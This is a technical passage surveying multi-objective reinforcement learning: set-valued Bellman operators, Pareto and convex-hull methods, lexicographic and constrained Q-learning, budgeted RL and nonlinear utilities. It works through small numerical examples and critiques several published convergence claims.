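A two-state example from the same paper shows why it uses whole functions. The paper works with costs, but the argument is the same for rewards. In both states, one action gives a reward of (1, 0) and the other gives (0, 1). Suppose the next state is equally likely to be state 1 or state 2 whichever action the agent takes, and γ is 0.9. Always taking the first action then has value (10, 0) from either state, and always taking the second has value (0, 10). No single policy in V\* attains both (10, 0) from state 1 and (0, 10) from state 2, because the first requires the agent to take the first action at every later step in both states, while the second requires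 it to take the second action at those same steps. An agent that remembered its starting state could attain both.

Backups that treat each state separately, as White's do, are still correct for any one starting state if policies may randomise. Achieving a vector that combines separate choices for each next state requires a policy that remembers which next state occurred. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that some randomised policy without this memory has the same value vector from that starting state. Feinstein and colleagues use this result to sketch a proof of the state-by-state equation.

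They also prove that V\* is the greatest fixed point of F, meaning that it contains every other fixed point. If V = F(V), every function in V is the value of following one decision rule for a step and then receiving the value given by another function in V. That function can be expanded in the same way. After k steps, the remaining function is multiplied by γᵏ, so its contribution shrinks to zero as k grows. The original function is therefore the value function of the policy made up of these rules, and so belongs to V\*.

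Feinstein and colleagues point out that the empty set also solves the equation, and there are less trivial solutions. One arises in a problem with a single state and two actions, which give rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). If a policy eventually takes the first action forever, it still does so after a first step is added or removed. The set of value vectors of all such policies therefore solves the equation. At γ = 0.9, this set contains every point on the line segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) except (0, 10).

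The solution becomes unique if we consider only non-empty compact sets, which are bounded and include all their limit points. Feinstein and colleagues do not claim this, but the proof is short. The Hausdorff distance between two such sets V and W is the smallest d for which every member of either set has a member of the other within d. Take any v in V and a w in W within d of it, and put the same decision rule in front of both. The rewards cancel, and what remains is γ times an average of v − w, which is at most γd. Every member of F(V) is therefore within γd of a member of F(W), and the same holds in the other direction:

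distance between F(V) and F(W) ≤ γ × distance between V and W

The argument does not require ranking vectors, so a small change in the estimates cannot cause the sudden switch that breaks the contraction in vector Q-learning. F also maps compact sets to compact sets, because the set of decision rules is compact and the backup is continuous. By Banach's theorem, F then has exactly one non-empty compact fixed point. This must be V\*, which contains every fixed point and is therefore closed, since adding any missing limit points would produce a larger fixed point. Repeated backups from any non-empty compact set converge to V\*, and each backup multiplies the error by at most γ.

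The closest published results are for a single objective. *Fixed Points of the Set-Based Bellman Operator* (2020) proves that this operator is a contraction in the Hausdorff distance when the costs of the process are uncertain but lie in a compact set. *Set-based value operators for non-stationary Markovian environments* (2022) extends the result to operators that depend on a parameter from a compact set. The derivation above has the same form, but the parameter is the decision rule and each state has several values.

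### Discarding dominated vectors can cause jumps

F keeps every attainable vector, but practical algorithms discard the dominated ones, and this step is not continuous. For example, when e is positive, neither of the points (0, 1) and (1, 1 − e) dominates the other, so both are on the front. When e is 0, the second point becomes (1, 1), which dominates (0, 1) and is the only point left on the front. So however small a positive e is, the front includes (0, 1), which is at distance 1 from the front at e = 0.

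Value iteration can keep a dominated policy on the computed front however many rounds it runs. Mandow, Pérez de la Cruz and Pozas (2020), in *Multi-Objective Dynamic Programming with Limited Precision*, observe that one policy's value may dominate another's even though their values over n steps are incomparable for every n. For example, suppose an agent can either take (0, 10) and stop, or earn (1, 1) at every step forever, with γ = 0.9. After n rounds, the estimate for the second option is 10 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ in each component. The true front is the single vector (10, 10), but the estimate never reaches 10, so (0, 10) stays on the computed front in every round. After 50 rounds, the designer still sees a choice between (0, 10) and about (9.95, 9.95).

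It is better to measure convergence on the region below the front, the set of all vectors that some stored vector matches or beats in every objective. In the example, the computed region after n rounds differs from the true one by at most 10 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 0.05 after 50 rounds. Discarding dominated vectors does not change the region. A backup also preserves order, so the results of a dominating vector match or beat any that the discarded vector would have produced. The contraction argument therefore applies to these regions, and value iteration with pruning converges at the usual rate. For costs, the corresponding region lies above the front, and Feinstein and colleagues note that researchers working on set-valued problems usually prefer it.

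### How large the front becomes

Mandow and colleagues identify a narrow class of problems in which the front stays small. If a process with q objectives is deterministic and undiscounted, lasts at most d steps, and has integer rewards within a range of R, its front has at most (Rd + 1)^(q−1) vectors. For example, a ten-step chain with a choice between rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) at each step has 1,024 policies but only 11 different value vectors.

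If any of these conditions fails, the front can grow exponentially. Discounting the same chain at γ = 0.5 gives each of the 1,024 policies its own value vector, and no vector dominates another because the two components always add up to the same total. Random transitions can have the same effect. If the agent can return to a state any number of times, the front can be infinite even with one non-terminal state, because each infinite sequence of choices may have its own vector. In 2020 Mandow and colleagues knew of no practical application of White's algorithm to general problems.

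To keep the sets small, they round every vector to a precision of ε before discarding the dominated ones. After n rounds, each set has at most ((Rn + 1)/ε)^(q−1) vectors. With R = 1, 20 rounds and a precision of 0.1, the limit is 210 vectors for two objectives and 44,100 for three. Each round adds an error of at most ε/2 per component, but discounting shrinks the errors from earlier rounds, so the total is at most ε/(2(1 − γ)), or 0.5 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

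### Storing only the corners

The 1,024 vectors in the discounted chain all lie on a straight line, so a designer who will use a weighted sum, or who accepts a random choice between policies, needs only the two endpoints. *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria* (Barrett and Narayanan, 2008) builds this reduction into the backup. Its convex hull value iteration follows White's algorithm but keeps only the vectors that are best under some weights. In the paper's example, a guinea pig in a maze can reach one of four food stashes, with hay and carrot as the objectives. The stashes have values (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). No stash dominates another, so White's algorithm would keep all four, but convex hull value iteration drops (0.7, 0.4) because it is never best under any weights.

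The correctness proof works with one list of weights at a time and tracks the highest weighted sum in each stored set. When a backup combines vectors from several next states, each vector can be picked independently, so the highest weighted sum of the combination is the average of the highest sums from each state. These maximums therefore follow ordinary value iteration for the weighted reward in every round and converge just as quickly. Envelope Q-learning is also meant to cover all trade-offs at once, but it uses a neural network and sampled weights.

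In the limit, the number of corners is finite even when the Pareto front is infinite, because for every list of weights some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and there are finitely many such policies. There can be as many corners as such policies, about a million for ten states and four actions. Adding two sets with n corners each in the simplest way takes time of order n to the power 2⌊d/2⌋, where d is the number of objectives and ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. Barrett and Narayanan consider this manageable for about five objectives or fewer. They expect the work to fall by a factor of about 2ᵈ if all weights must be positive.

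One test of the method used a small grid where an agent collects two resources and carries them home. Two cells hold enemies, each with a 10% chance of attacking when the agent enters. The three objectives are collecting each of the two resources and avoiding attacks. The method found six policies, each optimal for some positive weights on the objectives. For example, one goes straight to a single resource and avoids both enemies, while another collects both resources and passes through both enemies.

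Because the method stores answers for all weights, it can also use a different discount factor for each objective, as Barrett and Narayanan suggest. Unequal discounting changes the weights from step to step, but the hull already contains the best vector for the new weights.

### Learning the sets from experience

Both methods so far need to know the transition probabilities. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies* (Van Moffaert and Nowé, 2014) introduced Pareto Q-learning, which learns the sets by interacting with the environment. Ordinary Q-learning moves an old estimate a little towards a new target, but with sets it is unclear which old vector should move towards which new one. Labels could pair them, but the pairing fails whenever a new vector enters the next state's set or an old one becomes dominated.

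Van Moffaert and Nowé avoid the problem by storing two things separately for each state and action: the average immediate reward R(s, a), and the current set of non-dominated vectors in the next state, ND(s, a). The agent computes the set of Q-values only when it needs them:

Qset(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ ND(s, a)

After each step, the method updates the average reward and replaces ND(s, a) with the next state's latest front. If transitions are random, it keeps a separate reward average and set for each next state, counts how often each state occurs, and combines the sets as in White's backup. It therefore learns a small model of the process, whereas ordinary Q-learning works directly from samples.

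Separate storage also makes it easy to follow a chosen vector. In one of their examples, an undiscounted task starts with an action with reward (0.2, 0), followed by a choice among (0.9, 0.5), (2.0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6). If the designer wants a total of (2.2, 0.4), the agent subtracts the first reward and looks for an action with value (2.0, 0.4) in the next state. While the estimates are inexact, it takes the action whose vector is closest to that target.

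During learning, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes explores at random, so it needs a way to compare the actions' sets of vectors. Van Moffaert and Nowé tried three rules. One selects the action whose set has the largest hypervolume, and another selects the action that contributes the most vectors to the state's front. The third, the Pareto rule, picks at random among all actions that contribute at least one vector.

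They ran each experiment 50 times. On a stochastic grid with a straight front, where 5% of moves were random, all three rules came close to the full hypervolume. The Pareto rule did slightly better than the others, which kept returning to the same areas and stopped updating some vectors. On a deterministic treasure hunt with three objectives and ten optimal policies, the rules performed almost identically. On the original Deep Sea Treasure, they compared Pareto Q-learning with three single-policy learners. A linear learner with ten different weights again found only the two ends of the front, for a hypervolume of 768. With the same ten weights, a nonlinear learner based on the largest weighted distance from an ideal point reached 957. The third learner, which uses no weights and chooses actions by hypervolume, finished slightly below the linear one. Pareto Q-learning was slower at first than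 the two weighted learners but overtook all three, and with the Pareto rule it eventually found all ten policies.

Van Moffaert and Nowé give no formal proof of convergence. They argue that White's procedure converges and that the average rewards obviously do too. For episodes of bounded length, induction backwards from the last step completes the argument. If the agent keeps trying every action, the average rewards and transition frequencies converge, and so does the region below each state's front, though the set of vectors on the front may not. Suppose two actions give average rewards of (1, 1) and (0, 1), with independent noise in the second component. The running averages of that component keep overtaking each other, so the second action keeps returning to the front. The bound on length matters because a task can be certain to end and still have an infinite front, as in Mandow and colleagues'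 one-state example. Van Moffaert and Nowé limit the method only to tasks that end.

### Walking from corner to corner

If the transition probabilities are known and policies may randomise, the whole front can be computed without repeated backups on sets. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, start from one corner of the front and follow the edges to the others. They prove that the policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. For example, in Lu and colleagues' two-state problem, the corner (4, 8.5) belongs to the policy that takes the reward (1, 5) in the first state and (5, 2) in the second. Switching to (10, 1) in the second state leads to the next corner, (6.5, 8), and then switching to (5, 1) in the first state leads to the last, (12.5, 2).

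The algorithm finds its first corner by solving an ordinary single-reward problem with any positive weights. It then evaluates every policy that differs from the current one in a single state, discards the dominated results, and computes the flat faces that meet at the current corner. A face belongs to the Pareto front exactly when some strictly positive weights make all its points tie for best. The algorithm keeps those faces, adds their corners to a queue, and repeats until the queue is empty.

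With two objectives, a list of the corners is enough to reconstruct the front, because the front consists of the straight lines between neighbouring corners. With three, the front can combine flat faces with single edges that stick out from them, and reconstructing these from the corners takes extra work. Li and colleagues found such an edge in a problem with only four states and three actions.

"Almost always" excludes a set of problems that has probability zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range. Hand-built problems often fall into this set because they have exact ties. For example, in Feinstein and colleagues' two-state problem, the attainable values form a line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the policies at its ends differ in both states. The theorem also assumes the process can start in any state.

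For S states and A actions, the search evaluates up to S(A − 1) policies at each corner but solves only one optimisation problem in total. Optimistic linear support solves a new optimisation problem at each corner weight it visits. Li and colleagues argue that their method should be faster because planning takes far more computation than evaluation. But with 100 states and ten actions, it would evaluate up to 900 policies per corner, which could take more computation than one efficient planning run. In tests with three objectives, five or eight states and five to seven actions, the method found every face of the true front. It also scaled better than optimistic linear support in tests with four objectives. These are very small problems. The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of states, so no method that lists them all can be fast in every case.

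### Searching one region at a time

Computing the convex hull and walking along its edges both miss deterministic policies in the non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2024) introduce Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) in *Divide and Conquer* to search for them. IPRO repeatedly runs a single-objective solver to look for a policy that beats a given vector in every objective, and uses each result to rule out part of the objective space.

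In the dam example, policies A, B, C and D are worth (10, 0), (4, 4), (0, 10) and (3, 3), and here the operator may not randomise between them. Maximising each objective alone gives A and C, so every other Pareto-optimal vector must lie between (0, 0) and (10, 10). IPRO searches for a policy that beats (0, 0) in both objectives and finds B. Since B is Pareto-optimal, no policy beats (4, 4) in both. Two rectangles remain, one with more than 4 units of irrigation and at most 4 of safety, and the other with at most 4 of irrigation and more than 4 of safety. The solver finds no policy in either, so after three queries IPRO has proved that A, B and C are the complete Pareto front.

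IPRO can stop early with a guarantee on how much better a missing vector can be. After it finds B, any missing vector must lie below (10, 4) or (4, 10), so it can beat A in the first case, or C in the second, by at most 4 in any objective. Röpke and colleagues instead state the guarantee as a bound on the distance between vectors, which is false. Suppose the search has found (10, 0) and (0, 1) but not (5, 0.5). The best corner still possible is (10, 1), at distance 1 from (10, 0), so by their theorem every missing vector is within 1 of a known one. But (5, 0.5) is at distance 5 from both. The bound does hold for improvement, since (5, 0.5) beats (10, 0) only in the second objective, by 0.5. Bounding improvement amounts to measuring the error on the region below the front, which is also how Röpke and colleagues score their experiments.

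The number of queries grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective has a range of 10 and the designer accepts an error of 1, the bound is 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. In a known process, a solver can answer each query in polynomial time if policies may be randomised, but the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies with memory.

Röpke and colleagues therefore used deep reinforcement learning as an approximate solver and corrected earlier answers when later results contradicted them. They tested three versions of IPRO, one with a value-based learner (DQN) and two with learners that adjust the policy directly (A2C and PPO). They compared these with the envelope method, generalised policy improvement with corner weights, and Pareto conditioned networks, which are designed for deterministic tasks. The table shows the largest margin by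 which any missing vector could beat the discovered ones, averaged over five runs. Except on Deep Sea Treasure, the comparison front is estimated from the combined results of all the methods.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| Pareto conditioned networks | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
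| Policy improvement with corner weights | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The two weight-based methods did best on Minecart, whose designers gave it a convex front, and worst on Deep Sea Treasure, whose front is not convex. IPRO with A2C performed well on all three tasks, although IPRO generally needed more samples because it learns one policy per query. The value-based version of IPRO solved Deep Sea Treasure but did worst of all on Minecart, where transitions are random. Röpke and colleagues point to a mismatch between its action selection, which applies a nonlinear function to the rewards from the current run, and the query, which concerns the average over all runs.

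## What if some objectives must come first or stay within a limit?

A designer can rank the objectives in strict order of priority or set limits on some of them. Q-learning still converges under a strict order if the agent treats nearly equal values as ties. With a limit on an average return, the agent again uses a weighted sum but learns the weights, and the best policy may have to choose actions at random. Two published Bellman equations for problems with limits give the wrong policy in small examples.

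### A strict priority has no exchange rate

Under a lexicographic ordering, later objectives only break ties, so an operator who puts irrigation first prefers (10, 0) to (9.999, 1000).

No continuous utility function u can represent the lexicographic ordering. For every positive e, the vector (e, 0) ranks above (0, 1), so u(e, 0) would have to exceed u(0, 1). By continuity, u(e, 0) approaches u(0, 0) as e shrinks to 0, so u(0, 0) would be at least u(0, 1). This is a contradiction, because (0, 1) ranks above (0, 0). Discontinuous functions fail too. For each real number x, some rational number would lie between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). These intervals don't overlap for different x, so each x would need a different rational number, but there are more real numbers than rational numbers.

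Because a weighted sum is continuous, no fixed weights put the first objective strictly first in every problem. Weights of 1,000 and 1 rank (10, 2) above (10.001, 0), by 10,002 to 10,001, even though the second vector is better in the first objective. Some weights work for any given finite problem. If distinct policy values in the first objective are at least 0.001 apart and the second objective has a range of 10, a first weight above 10,000 is enough when the second weight is 1. But designers rarely know the smallest difference, and with such weights an error of 0.001 in the first objective outweighs the whole range of the second.

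*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes preferences that require a strict priority. Its "safety first" axiom concerns an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than every safe prospect. This conflicts with the continuity axiom of standard utility theory, under which an outcome ranked between two others is as good as some gamble between them. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that the remaining axioms lead to a vector of utilities ordered lexicographically. The safety first axiom is demanding, since an operator who accepts it for floods must give up any amount of irrigation to halve a one-in-a-million chance of a flood.

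### Orderings that rank every pair of vectors

Gabor and colleagues studied when the Bellman equation works for an ordering that can rank any two vectors. Their theorem for finite processes has three main conditions: evaluating a fixed policy must be a contraction, improving the value of a later state must never make an earlier state worse, and repeated backups with the best-ranked action must converge to a unique fixed point. Under these conditions, the fixed point is the optimal value, and an agent that takes the best-ranked action in every state is optimal.

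Ranking vectors by their smaller component violates the condition on later states. It puts (4, 4) above (10, 0), but adding a reward of (0, 10) to both gives (4, 14) and (10, 10), which reverses the order. Adding the same reward to both vectors does not change their lexicographic order.

For lexicographic orderings, Gabor and colleagues also require that each component of the value vector can be evaluated independently, meaning that its backup uses no other component. Separate discounted sums satisfy this condition. They could not use a contraction argument, because a small change in the estimates can switch the chosen action, so they took the components one at a time. The first component follows ordinary value iteration. They argue that its set of best actions eventually stops changing, after which the second component follows ordinary value iteration over those actions.

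That argument fails when actions tie only in the limit. Suppose γ is 0.9 and one action gives (10, 0) and ends the run. The other gives (1, 5) and then (1, 0) at every later step, for a discounted return of (10, 5). The second action is lexicographically best because the two tie on the first component and it is higher on the second. Value iteration from zero estimates its first component as 10 − 10 × 0.9ⁿ after n rounds, which is always below 10. The set of best actions does stop changing, but it contains only the wrong action, and the state's value stays at (10, 0) instead of (10, 5).

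Gabor and colleagues tested a model-based learner on tic-tac-toe, with winning or drawing as the first objective and finishing quickly as the second. Against a perfect opponent, it avoided defeat at 85% of the reachable end positions, compared with 73% for a learner with only the first objective. Against weaker opponents, the figures were 96–100% and 74–76%, and the two-objective learner won in about 3.3 moves instead of 4.2. It did better largely because it explored more, since untried moves looked quick. The single-objective learner did about as well once it also explored more.

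For some criteria, the state must include information about the past before these methods apply. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) gives first priority to minimising the largest cost along a route. Its value iteration adds the largest cost so far to the state, and keeps it there even when optimising objectives that are ordinary sums.

### Lexicographic Q-learning step by step

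Skalse and colleagues keep a separate Q-table for each objective and use a small tolerance τ. After a step from state s to state s′, the agent does the following:

1. Update Q₁(s, a) towards r₁ + γ max Q₁(s′, a′), over all actions in s′.
2. Keep the actions in s′ whose Q₁ is within τ of the highest.
3. Update Q₂(s, a) towards r₂ + γ max Q₂(s′, a′), over the kept actions only.
4. Among these, keep the actions whose Q₂ is within τ of the highest, and continue in the same way with Q₃ and the rest.

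To act, the agent applies the same filters in its current state and picks at random among the remaining actions. It also explores with a probability that shrinks towards zero.

Suppose τ is 0.05, γ is 0.9, the reward is (1, 0), and s′ has three actions with estimates (10, 2), (9.99, 5) and (8, 9). The target for Q₁ is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The first two actions pass the filter, so the target for Q₂ is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Without the filter it would be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which the agent could get only by choosing the third action, which is worse for the first objective.

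Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a lexicographically optimal one with probability 1 under five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- The rewards are bounded.
- Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy is certain to end the run.
- The learning rates satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions for every state-action pair.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than the smallest gap between distinct action values in any state, for any objective.

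As printed, the last condition rules out ties. This excludes exactly the problems where lower priorities matter, since the second objective affects the choice only when actions tie on the first. The proof requires only a gap g between distinct values. Once every error in Q₁ is below both τ/2 and (g − τ)/2, the filter keeps all actions tied for best and removes all worse ones. Q₂ then follows ordinary Q-learning over the correct actions, and the same argument applies to Q₃.

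The algorithm of Gabor and colleagues uses zero tolerance, so tiny estimation errors can decide which action the agent chooses. Suppose two actions are worth (5, 0) and (5, 10), but noise makes the estimates of the first objective 5.001 and 5.000. The agent discards the second action and loses 10 units on the second objective, even though the actions are equally good on the first. With a tolerance of 0.01, both actions pass and the agent chooses correctly. More data shrinks the errors but doesn't remove the problem, because the two errors are almost never exactly equal.

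Recent applications use a tolerance for this reason. *Let it Cook* (2026) trains agents to do a task well and, as a second priority, to make fewer decisions by waiting where possible. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives the example of two values, 0.999 and 0.998, that have not fully converged. Its method drops the tolerance for the last objective because no lower-priority objective remains to benefit from it.

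### Tests on safety tasks

Skalse and colleagues measured learning time on random processes with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and found that it grew more slowly than the number of objectives. They then tested neural-network versions on three tasks, with low cost as the first priority and reward as the second, and ran each algorithm ten times. The competing methods maximised reward under a limit on cost, which is a slightly different problem.

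On a cart-balancing task, the lexicographic Q-learner earned the most reward of the methods that learned to be safe. In a grid world with unsafe squares, it was the safest method but earned no reward. One move in ten there is random, so any route near an unsafe square carries some risk, and giving safety strict priority can rule out every route to the goal. At a busy road junction, every method had about as many collisions as a random driver, though the lexicographic methods still increased their reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but when the priority is safety, it means the car reaches its destination more often without having learned to avoid collisions.

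The convergence theorem also does not guarantee safety during learning. Learning from recorded data avoids taking unsafe actions during that time, and *LexiSafe* (2026) does this in two stages, first for safety and then for reward. Its bound on the number of samples grows with 1/ε², so halving the permitted error ε takes about four times as much data. The bound also depends on how well the data cover the policies learned in both stages. For example, a large record of cautious driving may be enough to learn a safe policy but not a fast one.

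### When the gap is unknown

If the tolerance is larger than the smallest gap, the agent may accept a loss in the first objective to gain in the second. Each choice loses at most τ, so the total loss is at most τ/(1 − γ), or 0.1 when τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove this limit for the first objective and state the same one for the second.

There is no such limit on the loss in a third objective. With a tolerance of 0.5, actions worth (10, 5, 100) and (9.8, 5.6, −100) both pass the first filter. The second filter then removes (10, 5, 100), because 5 is more than 0.5 below 5.6. The agent loses 0.2 in the first objective and 200 in the third.

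The limit for the second objective can also fail if a gap exactly equals the tolerance. Suppose τ is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and a later state offers (10, 0) or (9.5, 100). Noise keeps moving the second action in and out of the permitted set, so the agent's estimate of the second objective for going there is a mixture of 0 and 90. The agent may therefore reject an immediate (9, 30) and go to the later state, where only (10, 0) is then permitted. It loses 30 in the second objective, although the stated limit is 5. Skalse and colleagues mention that the policy might keep changing in this case, but not that their limit can fail.

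They suggest setting the tolerance as a proportion of the highest Q-value when the scale of the rewards is unknown. The tolerance is then zero if the highest Q-value is zero, as when the first objective counts accidents and some actions avoid them all. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* suggests using a percentage of the range between the highest and lowest Q-values. This works when some actions are clearly worse, but if all actions are equally good, the range consists only of noise and the filter again discards good actions.

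Another option is to reduce the tolerance slowly to zero. It eventually falls below any real gap, but it must shrink more slowly than the errors in the Q-values. Those errors can shrink very slowly. For a state that leads back to itself, learning rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on leave an error roughly proportional to n^−(1−γ) after n updates. At γ = 0.9, nearly a quarter of the initial error remains after a million updates. Skalse and colleagues conjecture that linking the tolerance to the rate at which the estimates change would give a guarantee.

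### Priorities that stop at a threshold

A thresholded lexicographic ordering counts an objective only up to a set level. Suppose irrigation is compared first, with a threshold of 4. The dam policies A (10, 0) and B (4, 4) then tie at 4, while C (0, 10) scores 0 and D (3, 3) scores 3. B beats A on flood safety, so the ordering selects B, which lies in a concave part of the Pareto front and which no weighted sum would select.

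A threshold on the total return makes the right action depend on the reward already received. Suppose each run must collect 5 units of the first objective. An agent reaches a state with either (5, 0) or (0, 0) and can finish by adding (5, 0) or (0, 5). If it has 5 units, it should take (0, 5) and end with (5, 5). If it has none, it should take (5, 0). The state's Q-values cover only future rewards, so they are the same in both cases. An agent that applies the threshold to these Q-values takes (5, 0) each time and sometimes ends with (10, 0). To choose correctly, it needs an augmented state that includes the reward so far.

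Gabor and colleagues faced a related problem with their hungry donkey, for which food counts only up to the amount it needs to survive. The truncated value has no Bellman recursion, so they truncated at every step, which gives a lower bound on that value. Suppose the donkey needs 5 units and a policy yields 10 or 0 with equal probability. The average is 5, which meets the requirement. But the recursion cuts the 10 to 5 before averaging, which gives 2.5, so the policy appears to fall short. That result would be right if the donkey had to eat enough in every run, but the original criterion concerned the average.

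*LPPG-RL* (2025) notes that value-based filters have to check every action, which limits them to discrete actions, and that several existing methods need thresholds tuned to the scale of the rewards. Its method instead adjusts the policy directly and projects each change so that it respects the higher-priority objectives.

### Limits as learned weights

A constrained problem maximises the average return of one objective while keeping another above or below a limit. Skalse and colleagues point out that the designer then needs to know which levels are attainable, whereas a lexicographic agent makes the first objective as good as possible without a target. But once the agent in a constrained problem meets the limit, it can work on the remaining objectives.

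The standard method is the Lagrangian, which charges a price λ for missing the limit. Suppose the dam operator wants as much flood safety as possible with average irrigation of at least 4. For a price λ, the agent maximises

safety + λ (irrigation − 4)

This is a weighted sum, so ordinary Q-learning can find the best policy for any fixed λ. An outer loop raises λ if irrigation falls short and lowers it if there is more than enough. Policy A scores 6λ, B scores 4, C scores 10 − 4λ and D scores 3 − λ. C is best when λ is below 1 and A is best when λ is above 1, so λ settles around 1, where both score 6.

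At that weight, a deterministic learner still returns A or C, which give irrigation of 10 and 0. The best solution is to choose A with probability 0.4 and C with probability 0.6, which gives an average of (4, 6). If the operator can't choose at random, B is the best permitted policy, but no weight makes the learner choose it. The mixture also leaves the fields dry in 60% of seasons, so it suits only an operator who cares about averages.

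Under strict priorities, an optimal policy never needs to be random, because each filter leaves an ordinary single-reward problem over the remaining actions. Shakerinava and colleagues likewise find that optimal policies keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case under priorities but not under constraints.

### Q-learning for several limits

Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, replace the search over penalty weights with a game. They subtract a constant from each reward so that every limit becomes "the average return must be at least 0". A policy meets all the limits exactly when its smallest average return is at least 0, so the agent tries to maximise that smallest return. If the designer also wants to maximise an objective, the method treats it as another limit and searches for the highest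 level that a policy can meet.

The agent stores a Q-value for each state, action and objective. At the next state it finds the action probabilities that maximise the smallest expected Q-value, and uses them in its update. The convergence theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the Robbins–Monro conditions hold for every combination of state, action and objective, and that every state is reachable from every other under every policy. Gattami and colleagues conclude that the method finds a policy that meets all the limits whenever a stationary policy can meet them.

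They tested it on a single state with rewards of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where only choosing the two actions equally often meets both limits, and the method found this solution. In a simulated queue with room for five customers, they placed the best achievable level between 9.55 and 9.625. Linear programming with known probabilities gave 9.62.

The optimality claim is nevertheless false, because the method balances the objectives separately in each state. Suppose a dry state offers (10, 0) or (4, 4), a wet state offers (0, 10) or (4, 4), and the next state is dry or wet with equal probability whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.9, the only solution of the method's equation is to take (4, 4) in both states, which gives (40, 40). Taking (10, 0) in the dry state and (0, 10) in the wet state gives (55, 45) or (45, 55), depending on the starting state. If both objectives had to reach at least 42, the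 method would reject a problem that has a solution.

The convergence proof also has a gap because it assumes that the balancing policy is the best response to whichever single objective is lowest. In the one-state test, the even choice is worth 0 in the first objective, but taking the first action once and then returning to the even choice is worth 1.

### A budget as part of the state

A Lagrangian learner has to train again when the limit changes. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) instead trains one agent that takes the limit, or budget, as an input. At each step the agent chooses an action and a budget for the next step. The backup finds the action probabilities with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost is within the budget, and breaks ties in favour of lower cost. Suppose the budget is 1, one action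 has cost 0 and reward 0, and another has cost 2 and reward 20. The agent then takes each action half the time, for an average reward of 10.

Carrara and colleagues prove that this operator is not a contraction when there are at least two actions. Their example uses γ = 0.9, a budget of 0.01 and no immediate reward or cost, with reward and cost given as a pair.

| | Table Q | Table Q′ |
|---|---|---|
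| Cautious action | (0, 0) | (0, 0.01) |
| Risky action | (1.11, 0.01) | (1.11, 0.02) |
| Choice within the budget | Risky | Cautious |
| Backup | (1, 0.009) | (0, 0.009) |

The tables differ by 0.01, but their backups differ by 1. Value iteration is therefore not guaranteed to converge, although it did in their experiments. They conjecture that the operator is a contraction on tables where an extra unit of cost changes the reward by less than 1/γ − 1, or 0.11 at γ = 0.9. This condition would require any two actions with the same cost to have the same reward, and their proof sketch does not show that backups preserve it.

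They also state that the optimal values are a fixed point of the operator. This fails when the next state is random, because the agent must set the next budget before it knows which state comes next. Suppose the next state is X or Y with equal probability, and the average cost may be at most 1. In both states, one action has no cost and no reward. The other has a cost of 2 and gives a reward of 20 in X but only 2 in Y. Without discounting, the best policy takes the costly action only in X, for an average reward of 10. The operator assigns both states a budget of 1, so the agent takes the costly action half the time in each, for an average reward of 5.5. The proof replaces the single limit at the start with a separate limit in every next state. Letting the next budget depend on the next state would fix the problem. An earlier algorithm by Craig Boutilier and Tyler Lu, for known processes with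 finitely many states, sorts the next states by the value gained per unit of cost.

Carrara and colleagues tested a neural-network version on a dialogue system and on simulated driving, where the car could overtake by using the opposite lane. One trained network did almost as well as a set of ten Lagrangian agents, each trained with a different weight on cost, and its results varied less between training runs. Exploration had to cover the whole range of budgets. In a maze with a risky, rewarding corridor and a safe, less rewarding one, an agent that explored only for reward gathered little data from the safe corridor and did badly on small budgets. The driving agent also exceeded its strictest limit, a budget of zero, with an average cost of about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means driving in the opposite lane all the time.

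## What happens to the Bellman equation when the utility is not linear?

With a nonlinear utility, a Bellman equation over states alone no longer identifies the best action, because the utility of future reward depends on the reward already collected. Under scalarised expected return (SER), the utility applies to average returns, and if it is concave, the designer can optimise how often the agent takes each action in each state. Under expected scalarised return (ESR), the utility applies to the return of each run, so the agent has to keep its past reward in an augmented state. This restores an ordinary Bellman equation, but over a much larger state space.

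### Why past reward matters

The Bellman equation divides a return into the next reward r and the discounted return γG that follows it. A weighted sum u divides in the same way:

u(r + γG) = u(r) + γ u(G)

Past reward can change which option is best when the utility is nonlinear, whereas under a linear utility it adds the same amount to every option's score and leaves their order unchanged. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can finish a run by adding either (1, 1) or (10, 0). The utility is the Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the objectives, which is zero if any objective gets nothing. If the agent has collected nothing so far, (1, 1) is better, with a Nash welfare of 1 against 0. If it has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), so (10, 0) is better, with a Nash welfare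 of 10 against about 3.3.

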